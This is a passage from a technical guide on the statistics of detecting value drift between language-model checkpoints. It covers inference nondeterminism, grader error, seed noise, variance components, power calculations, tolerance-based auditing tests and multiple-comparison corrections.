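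The flips happen almost entirely where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared the most probable next token at 32,640 positions when a small Qwen model ran alone and when it ran in a batch of 32. The token changed at 62 positions (0.19%), all of which were among the 4.3% where the top two scores were closest. Earlier work they cite found rates of 0.3% to 1.3% on larger models. In their own tests, no tokens changed with 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits than the commonly used 16-bit formats.

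Small rates of change per token add up in long answers. If changes were independent, a rate of 0.19% would alter more than half of all 400-token answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers to school mathematics problems differed between the two batch sizes. They also found that batch size made no difference at some sequence lengths, so a check on one prompt can make a setup look repeatable when it isn't. The effect doesn't grow steadily with batch size. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one greedy answer changed at token 58 in a batch of eight copies of the prompt but matched the original in batches of 32 and 128.

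A response's wording can change without changing its score. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt to GPT-4o-mini 20 or 30 times at temperature 0. The number of distinct texts was about 24% of the number of runs. Two answers counted as distinct even if they differed by only one word, so this result is little evidence of a difference in values.

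Scores can also change, at least when a model reasons at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports results from greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test with 30 problems, had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points with 16-bit arithmetic and almost none with 32-bit. The sampling formula gives about 9 points for 30 questions with one answer each and $p = 0.5$, so in that case greedy decoding was no steadier than ordinary sampling.

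Rounding therefore affects a value probe more when the answers are long. It will rarely change a one-letter answer unless two options are almost equally likely. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it picks an option, so its greedy answers can vary from run to run. Server load determines how they vary, which makes the spread of a few greedy reruns a poor estimate of the model's uncertainty. Evaluators can calculate the error if they instead sample at a fixed temperature above 0 and average the replicates.

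### Errors in grading

Open questions need a grader, and graders make mistakes. Suppose the grader only has to decide whether an answer supports a policy. Its sensitivity is the share of supporting answers that it marks as support. Its specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly marks as not supporting. If a share $p$ of the answers truly support the policy, the measured share $m$ includes the supporting answers that the grader catches and the other answers that it wrongly counts:

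$$m = \text{sens}\cdot p + (1-\text{spec})(1-p) = (1-\text{spec}) + (\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)\,p$$

If the grader's error rates are the same at both checkpoints, the constant term cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other:

$$m_2 - m_1 = (\text{sens}+\text{spec}-1)(p_2-p_1)$$

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 shrinks every change to 85% of its true size. If true support rises from 30% to 40%, measured support rises from 30.5% to 39%. If the grader's error rates stay constant, they can't create a change where there is none, and they can't reverse the direction of a real one unless the grader is worse than chance. This is a precise version of Kaplan's argument that an imperfect grader can still detect drift.

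The shrinkage reduces statistical power. The measured answers are still zeros and ones, so their sampling error stays about the same while the change gets smaller. An evaluator needs roughly $1/0.85^2$, or 1.4, times as many answers as with an error-free grader to detect the same true change with the same probability. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, the factor falls to 0.6, so the evaluator needs nearly three times as many. Dividing the measured change by the factor corrects its size but increases its standard error in the same proportion.

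Grading errors are a more serious problem when their rates change between checkpoints. Suppose 30% of answers support the policy at both checkpoints, but the share of the other answers that the grader wrongly counts as support rises from 5% to 10%. Those other answers are 70% of the total, so the measured score rises by $0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.035$ even though the model's position hasn't changed. This increase is slightly larger than the sampling error of 0.032 in the earlier example, and unlike sampling error, it doesn't shrink as the evaluator collects more answers.

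Post-training could easily cause such a rise, because it changes how answers read. For example, a later checkpoint may learn to set out the case for a policy at length before declining to take a side, and a grader may give too much weight to the opening. In general, if $f = 1-\text{spec}$ is the false-positive rate, the measured change is

$$m_2 - m_1 = (\text{sens}_1 - f_1)(p_2-p_1) + p_2(\text{sens}_2-\text{sens}_1) + (1-p_2)(f_2-f_1)$$

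The last two terms can also hide a real change. If the new style makes the grader miss more supporting answers, so that its sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.80, measured support drops by 3 percentage points when true support is 30%.

Lin recommends checking a model grader against human coders by refining the grading prompt on one set of hand-labelled answers and then testing the final version on another. To measure drift, researchers need labelled answers from both checkpoints, because a grader that agrees with the coders on the old checkpoint's answers may be less accurate on the new checkpoint's style. The check also needs a large sample. If 100 answers are labelled per checkpoint, about 70 of them will not support the policy. A grader that wrongly counts 5% of non-supporting answers as supportive at the first checkpoint and 10% at the second would misgrade three or four answers and then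 seven, a gap that chance often produces. For an 80% probability of detecting that rise, evaluators need about 435 non-supporting answers from each checkpoint, which means labelling more than 600 answers from each.

A grader's error rates can also change when a company updates the model behind it. Lin lists silent updates among the reasons that studies fail to replicate. Evaluators can avoid this problem by storing every answer and grading all the checkpoints together, in mixed order, with one version of the grader. A new style of answer can still affect that grader's scores. Random inconsistency in how a grader scores the same text matters much less, because it averages out over many answers if the errors are unrelated.

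### Seeds and neighbouring checkpoints

Retraining with another seed or stopping the run a little earlier would produce a somewhat different score, even with perfect grading and unlimited replicates. For claims about the training recipe, these differences count as noise.

*Signal and Noise*, which provides some of the clearest measurements, trained 20 models of about a billion parameters. Ten differed only in their starting weights and ten only in the order of the training data. It also tracked scores during single runs.

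| Kind of noise | How the researchers calculated it |
|---|---|
| Seed noise | Average each run's scores over its last checkpoints, then take the standard deviation across runs with different starting weights |
| Data-order noise | The same, across runs with different data orders |
| Total variation | Average the absolute change between neighbouring checkpoints over a whole run, then subtract the average net improvement |
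| Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise | Take the standard deviation of the scores of the last $n$ checkpoints of one run |

To compare benchmarks with different average scores, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores by their mean. For example, a standard deviation of 1 point with a mean of 50 gives a relative noise of 0.02.

Benchmarks with noisier scores across the last checkpoints also had more of the other kinds of noise. Across benchmarks, the relative noise of the last checkpoints explained 82% of the variance in seed noise ($R^2 = 0.82$), 86% in data-order noise and 95% in total variation. This helps evaluators who can't train a model ten times, because the last checkpoints of a single run require no extra training. However, a high $R^2$ doesn't mean that the kinds of noise are equal in size, so an evaluator can't use the checkpoint figure as the seed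 figure.

The estimate also needs enough checkpoints. With 20, the standard deviation was usually within 20% of the 30-checkpoint value on most benchmarks, but with five the difference was often larger. Some benchmarks, such as BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, looked precise by the usual statistical measures, but their scores still fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint. Standard errors based only on items and answers would not have included this variation.

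Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces noise. One study used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model. When models were compared by their average score on 30 tasks, averaging over several final checkpoints instead of using one raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%. Wang describes a larger gain when comparing two training runs from the same starting checkpoint on a software engineering test. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

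*Signal and Noise* studies capability benchmarks, where answers are right or wrong, and mostly looks at pretraining. Its definitions also apply to value probes, but its measurements may not. Value items often have no correct answer for training to keep moving the model toward, so scores could fluctuate more. Post-training runs are also short, and scores may still be rising or falling steadily at the last few checkpoints. The standard deviation of those scores would then include a real trend as noise. Evaluators would have to measure the noise again on their own probe.

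Sampling error shrinks as items are added because the random draws are independent from one item to the next. A training seed, however, affects every answer of the finished model at once, and Wang notes that the averaging formula fails for this reason. If a new seed typically shifts support for a policy by 0.03 on all items together, the score will typically shift by 0.03 whether there are 50 items or 5,000.

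*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows how ignoring variation between training runs can waste researchers' time. The researchers fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and spent several weeks interpreting small differences between datasets and recipes. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds. The scores on a 1,000-item test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a 7.7-point range, which was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain.

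The researchers put the variation between training runs at roughly twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 points for a test of that size. The comparison is loose because it seems to compare the range of three scores with a margin of error. If the 3.4 points are a conventional 95% margin, the corresponding standard deviation is about 1.7, against 4.4 for the three runs, so the variation between runs would be more than twice the sampling error. But three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and the researchers' 95% interval for it runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Assuming a standard deviation of 4.4, they calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% probability, and about 40 seeds for an effect of 3.2 points.

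The run with the low score of 68.7 also left out the requested answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. In another comparison on logic problems, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. The model answered "unknown" instead, which the researchers interpreted as a change in its default answer rather than a loss of reasoning ability. A similar shift on a value probe, from "support" to "neutral", would look the same as real drift in the model's values.

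Other properties barely changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the median length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. So a single figure for seed noise won't cover every measure, even within one model. In Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned models, compliance with unsafe requests differed by nine points between seeds, which suggests that safety behaviour can vary as much as accuracy did here.

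### When random shifts add up over rounds

In repeated post-training, each round usually starts from the previous round's checkpoint, so the random shifts caused by each round's seed accumulate. If $u_i$ is the shift in round $i$, the total shift after $n$ rounds is $u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n$. When the shifts are independent and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their variances add up to $n\sigma^2$, so the total follows a random walk with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. If the standard deviation is 0.03 per round, it grows to $0.03 \times 3 = 0.09$ after nine rounds, even when training doesn't systematically push the model in any direction.

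About a third of such chains would end more than nine points from where they started. Many would look like trends along the way, because each score includes all the earlier shifts. If the shifts are symmetric, a random walk stays on one side of its starting point for $n$ rounds with probability $2\binom{2n}{n}/4^n$, which is 37% for nine rounds. So even a recipe that doesn't push support for a policy either way can leave it above its original level in all nine rounds, and an evaluator who saw this might well conclude that the recipe was pushing it up.

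Better measurement doesn't resolve this, because the random walk happened in the model's weights. More items and replicates would confirm that this model has drifted by nine points, but not that another run of the same training recipe would move a model the same way.

Suppose the recipe has a systematic push of 0.01 per round. After nine rounds the push totals 0.09, which is no larger than the typical random shift, so the developer can't separate the two with one chain. If the developer runs $R$ chains from the same starting checkpoint with different seeds, the standard error of their average shift is $0.09/\sqrt{R}$. The developer needs about eight chains to have an 80% chance of detecting the push, or about ten if the spread has to be estimated from the chains themselves.

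In principle one very long chain could do the same job. The push grows in proportion to $n$ and the random part only to $\sqrt{n}$, so about 71 rounds would be enough, nearly the same amount of training as eight chains of nine rounds. But that calculation relies on independent shifts, and in these chains a model's outputs become training data for its successor, so a shift in one round may well influence the next. A simple way to describe this is to let each round multiply the existing shift by a factor $\phi$ before adding a new random one:

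$$d_n = \phi\, d_{n-1} + u_n$$

With $\phi = 1$, this is the random walk. With $\phi = 0.8$, training partly undoes earlier shifts, and the typical total after nine rounds is 0.05. With $\phi = 1.1$, training amplifies them, and the typical total is 0.14. Roe and colleagues observed traits fading under some training methods and growing under others.

A single chain is most misleading when training amplifies chance shifts. A chance shift in an early round grows steadily, producing a smooth, accelerating trend in a direction that depends on the random seed. Repeated chains would reveal this because some would rise and others fall, whereas a systematic push would move most of them the same way. Both outcomes should worry a developer, but the remedies differ. Changing the data might remove a systematic push, while amplified chance requires something that stops shifts from growing from round to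 round, such as restarting each round from the original weights.

Repeating one round several times from the same checkpoint with different seeds takes less compute than repeating full chains. The spread of the results estimates $\sigma$, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives a band for a random walk over $n$ rounds. With five repeats the estimate is rough. A measured spread of 0.03 is compatible with true values from about 0.02 to 0.09, so the band after nine rounds could be from 0.05 to 0.26. A drift well outside even the widest band would be hard to explain as an ordinary random walk, but it could still come from chance shifts that later rounds amplify, which repeating a single round can't detect.

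## Calculating the error of a difference between two checkpoints

Suppose an evaluator finds that support for a policy rose by ten points between two checkpoints. To judge whether the rise is real, the evaluator needs to know how large a difference the errors from items, wordings, sampling and training could produce together. Some of these errors affect both checkpoints equally and cancel in the difference, so adding them all up gives the wrong answer. The calculation therefore starts with a statistical model that splits each score into parts.

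### Which parts of a score cancel

Let $Y_{tiwr}$ be the score when checkpoint $t$ answers item $i$ in wording $w$ for the $r$-th time. The model treats it as a sum:

$$Y_{tiwr} = \mu + I_i + W_w + (IW)_{iw} + C_t + (CI)_{ti} + (CW)_{tw} + (CIW)_{tiw} + e_{tiwr}$$

| Part | Meaning | In the difference, if both checkpoints get the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | Overall average | Cancels |
| $I_i$ | This item draws more or less support than others | Cancels |
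| $W_w$ | This wording raises or lowers support on every item | Cancels |
| $(IW)_{iw}$ | This wording has an extra effect on this item | Cancels |
| $C_t$ | The checkpoint's general level of support | Stays, and is the change the evaluator is looking for |
| $(CI)_{ti}$ | The checkpoint departs from its general level on this item | Stays |
| $(CW)_{tw}$ | The wording affects this checkpoint more than the other | Stays |
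| $(CIW)_{tiw}$ | The same, for one item in one wording | Stays |
| $e_{tiwr}$ | Random variation between replicates | Stays |

The $(CW)_{tw}$ part covers the case described earlier, where a format effect that grows or shrinks during training looks like a change in values.

Each part that stays contributes a variance component to the difference $D$ between the two average scores. Let $\delta_I^2$ be the variance of the change from item to item, $\delta_W^2$ its variance from wording to wording, $\delta_{IW}^2$ the variance peculiar to single combinations of item and wording, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance between replicates. With $N$ items, $M$ wordings of each and $K$ replicates, the variance of the difference is

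$$\operatorname{Var}(D) = \frac{\delta_I^2}{N} + \frac{\delta_W^2}{M} + \frac{\delta_{IW}^2}{NM} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{NMK}$$

The standard error is the square root of this sum. More items shrink every term except $\delta_W^2/M$, which only more wordings can reduce.

Graders add terms of the same form. If the model's way of answering changes and shifts the scores on all items and wordings together, that shift is part of $C_t$, so the formula doesn't include it in the error.

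### Pairing the items

Statisticians call it pairing when both checkpoints answer the same items and the evaluator analyses the differences item by item. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. If the two scores have standard errors $SE_A$ and $SE_B$, and the item scores have a correlation of $\rho$ between the models, the standard error of the paired difference is

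$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\rho\, SE_A\, SE_B}$$

When the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by the fraction $\rho$. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training, so their scores should be even more strongly correlated.

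Pairing removes differences between items but not differences between replicates, so extra replicates are more useful in a comparison than in a single score. Miller considers questions scored 0 or 1, whose probabilities of scoring 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With one answer per question, replicate error makes up two thirds of the variance of one model's score. If the two models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, replicate error makes up four fifths of the variance of the paired difference.

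The standard error needs one more adjustment when items are related. Reading tests often ask many questions about one passage, and Miller found that treating such questions as independent made the standard error on one test about three times too small. Items in a value probe are related in the same way when they share a scenario or are different wordings of one item.

### Estimating the components from a pilot

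Evaluators don't know the variance components in advance, but they can estimate them using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. They first run a small pilot, called a G-study, to estimate the components. Then, in a D-study, they put the estimates into a formula like the one for $\operatorname{Var}(D)$ to predict the error of any design they are considering.

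Suppose that in a pilot both checkpoints answer 20 items in six wordings each. Subtraction gives 120 differences. The evaluator averages the 20 differences for each wording and finds that the six averages have a variance of 0.0035. Part of this is leftover variation from the individual differences. If the leftover variance, after removing the item and wording averages, is 0.020, then averaging over 20 items leaves $0.020/20 = 0.001$ of it in each wording's average. Subtracting gives

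$$\delta_W^2 = 0.0035 - 0.0010 = 0.0025$$

and so $\delta_W = 0.05$. The component for items comes from the 20 item averages in the same way, with the leftover variance divided by six.

Six wordings give only a rough estimate of $\delta_W$. By the usual approximation, this pilot is compatible with values from about 0.02 to 0.14. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same problem with simulated ratings of written requests. With four prompts and three grading models, the estimated variance in severity between the grading models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which are easy to add.

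The simulation also shows why agreement between repeated runs is a poor guide to reliability. Repeated runs of a single prompt and grading model agreed almost perfectly, with a median coefficient of 0.93. But the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74 once Kishore counted the choice of prompt and model as sources of error. Five runs with the same prompt and model raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88. The data are artificial, so these numbers illustrate the method but aren't evidence of how real graders behave.

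Generalizability theory distinguishes relative error, which changes how the measured objects compare with one another, from absolute error, which also includes anything that shifts all their scores together. Comparing two checkpoints on identical prompts involves only relative error. A claim that a checkpoint supports a policy 60% of the time, or more than the average American does, involves absolute error, so it needs a wider margin of error than a claim about drift based on the same data.

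### A worked example

All inputs in this example are assumed. A probe has 50 items, and average support rises by 0.10 between two checkpoints. The item scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 at each checkpoint and a correlation of 0.8 between checkpoints. The measured change has a standard deviation of 0.05 across wordings. If the training round were repeated with new seeds, the new checkpoint's score would have a standard deviation of 0.04 across the repeats. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors.

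| Comparison | Variance of the difference | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different items at each checkpoint | $2 \times 0.40^2/50 = 0.00640$ | 0.080 | 0.157 |
| Same items | $0.00640 \times (1-0.8) = 0.00128$ | 0.036 | 0.070 |
| Same items, counting the error from one shared wording | $0.00128 + 0.05^2 = 0.00378$ | 0.061 | 0.120 |
| Same items in ten wordings | $0.00128 + 0.05^2/10 = 0.00153$ | 0.039 | 0.077 |
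| Claim about the recipe, one run of the round | $0.00153 + 0.04^2 = 0.00313$ | 0.056 | 0.110 |
| Claim about the recipe, three runs | $0.00153 + 0.04^2/3 = 0.00206$ | 0.045 | 0.089 |

With different items at each checkpoint, the rise of 0.10 is well within the noise. Pairing the items cuts the margin of error to 0.070, and the rise looks clear. But the same data can also give a margin of 0.120, and the smaller margin is right only for a claim about that one wording. An evaluator who wants to say that support for the policy has risen, however the question is worded, has to use 0.120, which makes the rise indistinguishable from noise. Using ten wordings reduces the margin to 0.077, which is small enough to distinguish the rise from noise.

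This figure is slightly cautious because the item part stays at 0.00128 in the table, although using ten wordings also averages out some of the variation within items. If 0.020 of the variance in each item's measured change is leftover variation, as in the pilot, the margin falls to 0.067. Treating the 500 combinations of item and wording as 500 independent items is a much worse mistake and gives a margin of 0.022.

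For a claim about the recipe, the evaluator counts the variation between seeds only once, because every run of the round starts from the same old checkpoint. With one run, the margin of error is 0.110, so the evaluator can say that this checkpoint has changed but not that the recipe tends to produce the change. Three runs are just enough to support the claim about the recipe.

These margins treat the seed spread as known, but it usually has to be estimated, which takes at least two runs. When the seed is the only source of error and its spread is estimated from three runs, the multiplier is 4.30, not 1.96. In this example the seed contributes only about a quarter of the variance, and the standard Welch-Satterthwaite correction widens the margin from 0.089 to about 0.094. If the three runs had shown a spread of 0.10, the seed would contribute most of the variance, and the correction would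 widen the margin from 0.137 to about 0.19.

### These items, or items like them

The margins in the table also assume that the evaluator wants to generalize beyond the probe's 50 items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) presents statistical models for AI benchmarks. Its summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of question scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

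For a value probe, treating the items as fixed removes $\delta_I^2/N$ from the variance. If half of the paired variance in the worked example came from replicate error, the margin for one wording would shrink from 0.070 to 0.050. But the result would then support only the claim that "the model gives more favourable answers to these 50 questions", rather than the broader claim that "the model has become more favourable to immigration". Value drift usually refers to the broader claim. The narrower one can still be useful, such as when a developer wants to know whether a round changed the answers to a fixed list of sensitive questions.

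The NIST work estimates the components with generalized linear mixed models, which fit effects for questions and models jointly and usually work on the log-odds of an answer. This method relies on more assumptions than simple averaging, but it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy in tests with 22 models on three benchmarks. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables and judgments of whether arguments are valid. They answered each table problem more consistently than each logic problem, but their accuracy varied more from one table problem to another. An evaluator with a fixed budget would therefore gain more from new questions on the table task and more from replicates on the logic task. A value probe with several topics may also need more new questions for some topics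 and more replicates for others.

### The smallest change a design can find

A 95% margin of 0.077 doesn't mean that the design reliably finds changes of 0.077. If the true change is exactly that large, chance error pushes the measured change below the margin half the time. To find a change with 80% probability, its true size has to exceed the margin by another 0.84 standard errors. For the design with ten wordings, the minimum detectable change is

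$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.039 \approx 0.11$$

The test would detect a true change of 0.10 only about 72% of the time, so an evaluator who observed a clear rise of that size was a little lucky.

Miller turns this calculation into a formula for the number of questions. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance across questions of the true difference between two models, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ their average replicate variances, $K_A$ and $K_B$ the numbers of replicates, and $\delta$ the smallest difference worth finding. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power,

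$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 0.03 takes 969 questions when replicate error is zero and the two models' question scores are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$. Each score has a variance of 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so $\omega^2$ is $1/12 + 1/12 - 2/24 = 1/12$. The formula is right, and with this value it gives 727 questions. With 198 questions and an average replicate variance of 1/6, raising the number of replicates per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable change from about 13 points to 7.

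The formula has no term for wordings, so it can give a minimum detectable change that is too small to achieve with any number of items. With $\delta_W = 0.05$ and one wording, the minimum detectable change can't fall below $2.80 \times 0.05 = 0.14$, even if the probe has a million items. With ten wordings, the lower limit is 0.044. An evaluator who wants to detect changes of three points (0.03) would need at least 22 wordings, plus enough items to make the rest of the error negligible.

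### What happens when error bars leave parts out

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory to several kinds of evaluation and calls the combined framework Total Evaluation Error. The framework accounts for variation from items, wordings, graders, temperatures, replicates and their interactions. Naive standard errors, calculated from the spread of item scores under a single wording and a single grader, were 53% to 70% smaller than the framework's, so the naive intervals should have been 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide.

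One test used AILuminate, a benchmark of whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Messing took 141 responses from four chat models and had three other models grade each one as safe or unsafe. Each grader graded every response eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 grades. The choice of graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between graders about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%.

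Graders matter so much here partly because the shares refer to the average over all responses, and a component that is small in single grades can contribute the most to the variance of that average. Suppose differences in graders' general strictness make up only 1% of the variance of single grades, and differences between responses make up 35%. Averaging over 141 responses and three graders leaves $1/3 = 0.33$ from the graders but only $35/141 = 0.25$ from the responses.

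The 43.8% figure probably overstates the problem for measuring drift. It measures how much the average safety score depends on who grades, and most of that dependence cancels if the same graders score both checkpoints. Disagreement about particular responses is less likely to cancel, because a new checkpoint produces new responses.

Messing also shows that naive intervals can become less reliable as the data grow. He took 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and had three models grade each comparison under five wordings. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of grader and wording. Naive 95% intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. The interval narrows around the average for that one combination, and more data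 doesn't bring that average closer to the target. Messing's fuller intervals contained the target at least 95% of the time. They were somewhat too wide for this target because they also allow for new graders and wordings, while the target covers only those in the test.

The same thing happens in the worked example. If the evaluator uses one wording and reports the margin of 0.070, the interval contains the true change about 75% of the time. With 500 items instead of 50, the margin shrinks to 0.022, and the interval contains the true change only about 33% of the time. If nothing has changed, an evaluator using 500 items would therefore wrongly report a change about two times in three.

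Pairing doesn't remove the interaction between a model and its harness, the program that passes the model its instructions and carries out its commands. Messing's analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, measures this interaction using 17 models run under six harnesses. Harnesses suited some models better than others, and the interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The benchmark's published intervals, which account only for variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, while Messing's intervals separated none. The interaction is probably smaller for two checkpoints of one model, which are more alike than these models, but an evaluator would have to measure it to know.

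### Why studies disagree about wording

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects of wording than Messing did. It altered the questions of eight common benchmarks without changing the correct answers, by adding typos, splitting or merging words, putting quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, inserting emotional phrases and paraphrasing the text. It divided the variance of the right-or-wrong scores into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

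In the AILuminate test, Messing reworded the graders' instructions and left the graded responses unchanged, while Romanou and colleagues changed the text that the tested model had to answer, often by damaging it. Their paraphrases lowered scores much less than their typos and padding did. Even the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered the average score over six multiple-choice benchmarks by no more than 1.2 points for seven of the eight models, though it lowered GPT-5's by 5.7 points.

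The shares also refer to different variances. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of single answers, while Messing divides the variance of the average. Changes in opposite directions largely cancel in an average, as they do with reordered options. Romanou and colleagues also acknowledge that their half is an upper limit, because each version ran only once and the half therefore includes ordinary sampling noise.

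The choice of wordings alone can determine the result. When Messing tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, he excluded a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many responses to it ended before giving an answer. If he had included it and scored those responses as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance. Before running a pilot, an evaluator therefore has to decide which wordings count as the same question. The next section discusses this choice.

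The result in *Brittlebench* most relevant to drift is that the prompt changes affected models unevenly. The most harmful type of padding lowered scores by an average of 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. If a round of training altered a model's sensitivity to stray punctuation by a tenth of that gap, a probe with one oddly formatted prompt would show a shift of about two points on identical items.

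### Changes too small to matter

A test for any difference will eventually find one, because training changes every checkpoint a little. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) built a test of whether two sets of texts come from the same model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 samples of computer code and asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected the fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through the data (42 training steps). This helps detect whether a company has secretly replaced a model, but a developer comparing two checkpoints already knows that the model has changed and wants to know whether the change is large enough to act on.

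The simplest remedy is to choose a tolerance in advance and compare the whole interval with it. In the worked example with ten wordings, the interval for the change runs from 0.023 to 0.177. A developer who considers shifts below 0.05 harmless can conclude that support rose, but not that it rose by more than the tolerance. Checking the whole interval also helps developers avoid treating a small measured change as evidence that little has changed. If the measured change had been 0.02, the interval would have run from −0.057 to 0.097, which is compatible with no drift and with a rise of nearly 0.10.

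Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, build a tolerance into a test that an evaluator can stop at any time. Both checkpoints answer each prompt, and a scoring program rates the answers from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The procedure resembles a series of bets against the claim that the two sets of scores differ by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. After each prompt, the program multiplies that wealth by

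$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the scores of the old and new checkpoints. The function $\phi$ is a small neural network that Richter and colleagues train to tell the two checkpoints' scores apart. They train it only on earlier prompts, so it can't exploit chance patterns in the prompt it is betting on. The distance that $\epsilon$ limits is the largest average gap $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ that any network of this kind could achieve. It can therefore pick up a change in the spread of the scores as well as in their average.

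If the true distance is within the tolerance, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator reports a shift if the wealth reaches 20. Because the 1 in 20 limit covers the whole sequence, the evaluator can check after every batch. Checking that often with an ordinary test would produce extra false alarms.

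Suppose for simplicity that the gap is 0.1 on every prompt. With no tolerance, the wealth grows by 10% each time and passes 20 after 32 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.05, reaching 20 takes 67 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.1, the wealth shrinks, so the test never reports a shift.

Richter and colleagues first tried the test without a tolerance. They fine-tuned three small models to undo their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. The test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when they compared a model with itself.

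To choose a tolerance, they measured how far harmless changes move the scores. For toxicity, they used the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings (0.0038). At that tolerance, the test flagged all five versions of Llama 3 they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. For translation, they used the distance between a plain prompt and one with solved examples (0.0072). At that tolerance, the test distinguished a specialised multilingual model from Llama 3 in nearly all cases after 100 samples.

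Someone evaluating a model's values could set the tolerance $\epsilon$ based on how much rewording the prompts shifts an unchanged model's results. But that tolerance applies only to the behaviour, prompts and scoring program in the test. Richter and colleagues note that their test isn't designed to detect changes confined to rare prompts.

### Testing many values at once

A developer usually checks more than one value. If nothing has changed and the developer tests 20 values independently, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will look significant 64% of the time. Ten such rounds make 200 tests, which would produce about ten false alarms on average.

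The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5% but makes each test less sensitive. For 20 values, the multiplier for the margin rises from 1.96 to 3.02, and the minimum detectable change of the ten-wording design rises from 0.11 to 0.15.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes, for example to 5%. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/m$, and reports the changes with the $k$ smallest p-values. Suppose 20 tests give p-values of 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006 and 0.02, with the rest above 0.05. The third is below its limit of 0.0075 and the fourth is above 0.010, so the evaluator reports three changes. With Bonferroni,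 the limit is 0.0025 for every test, so the evaluator would report only one.

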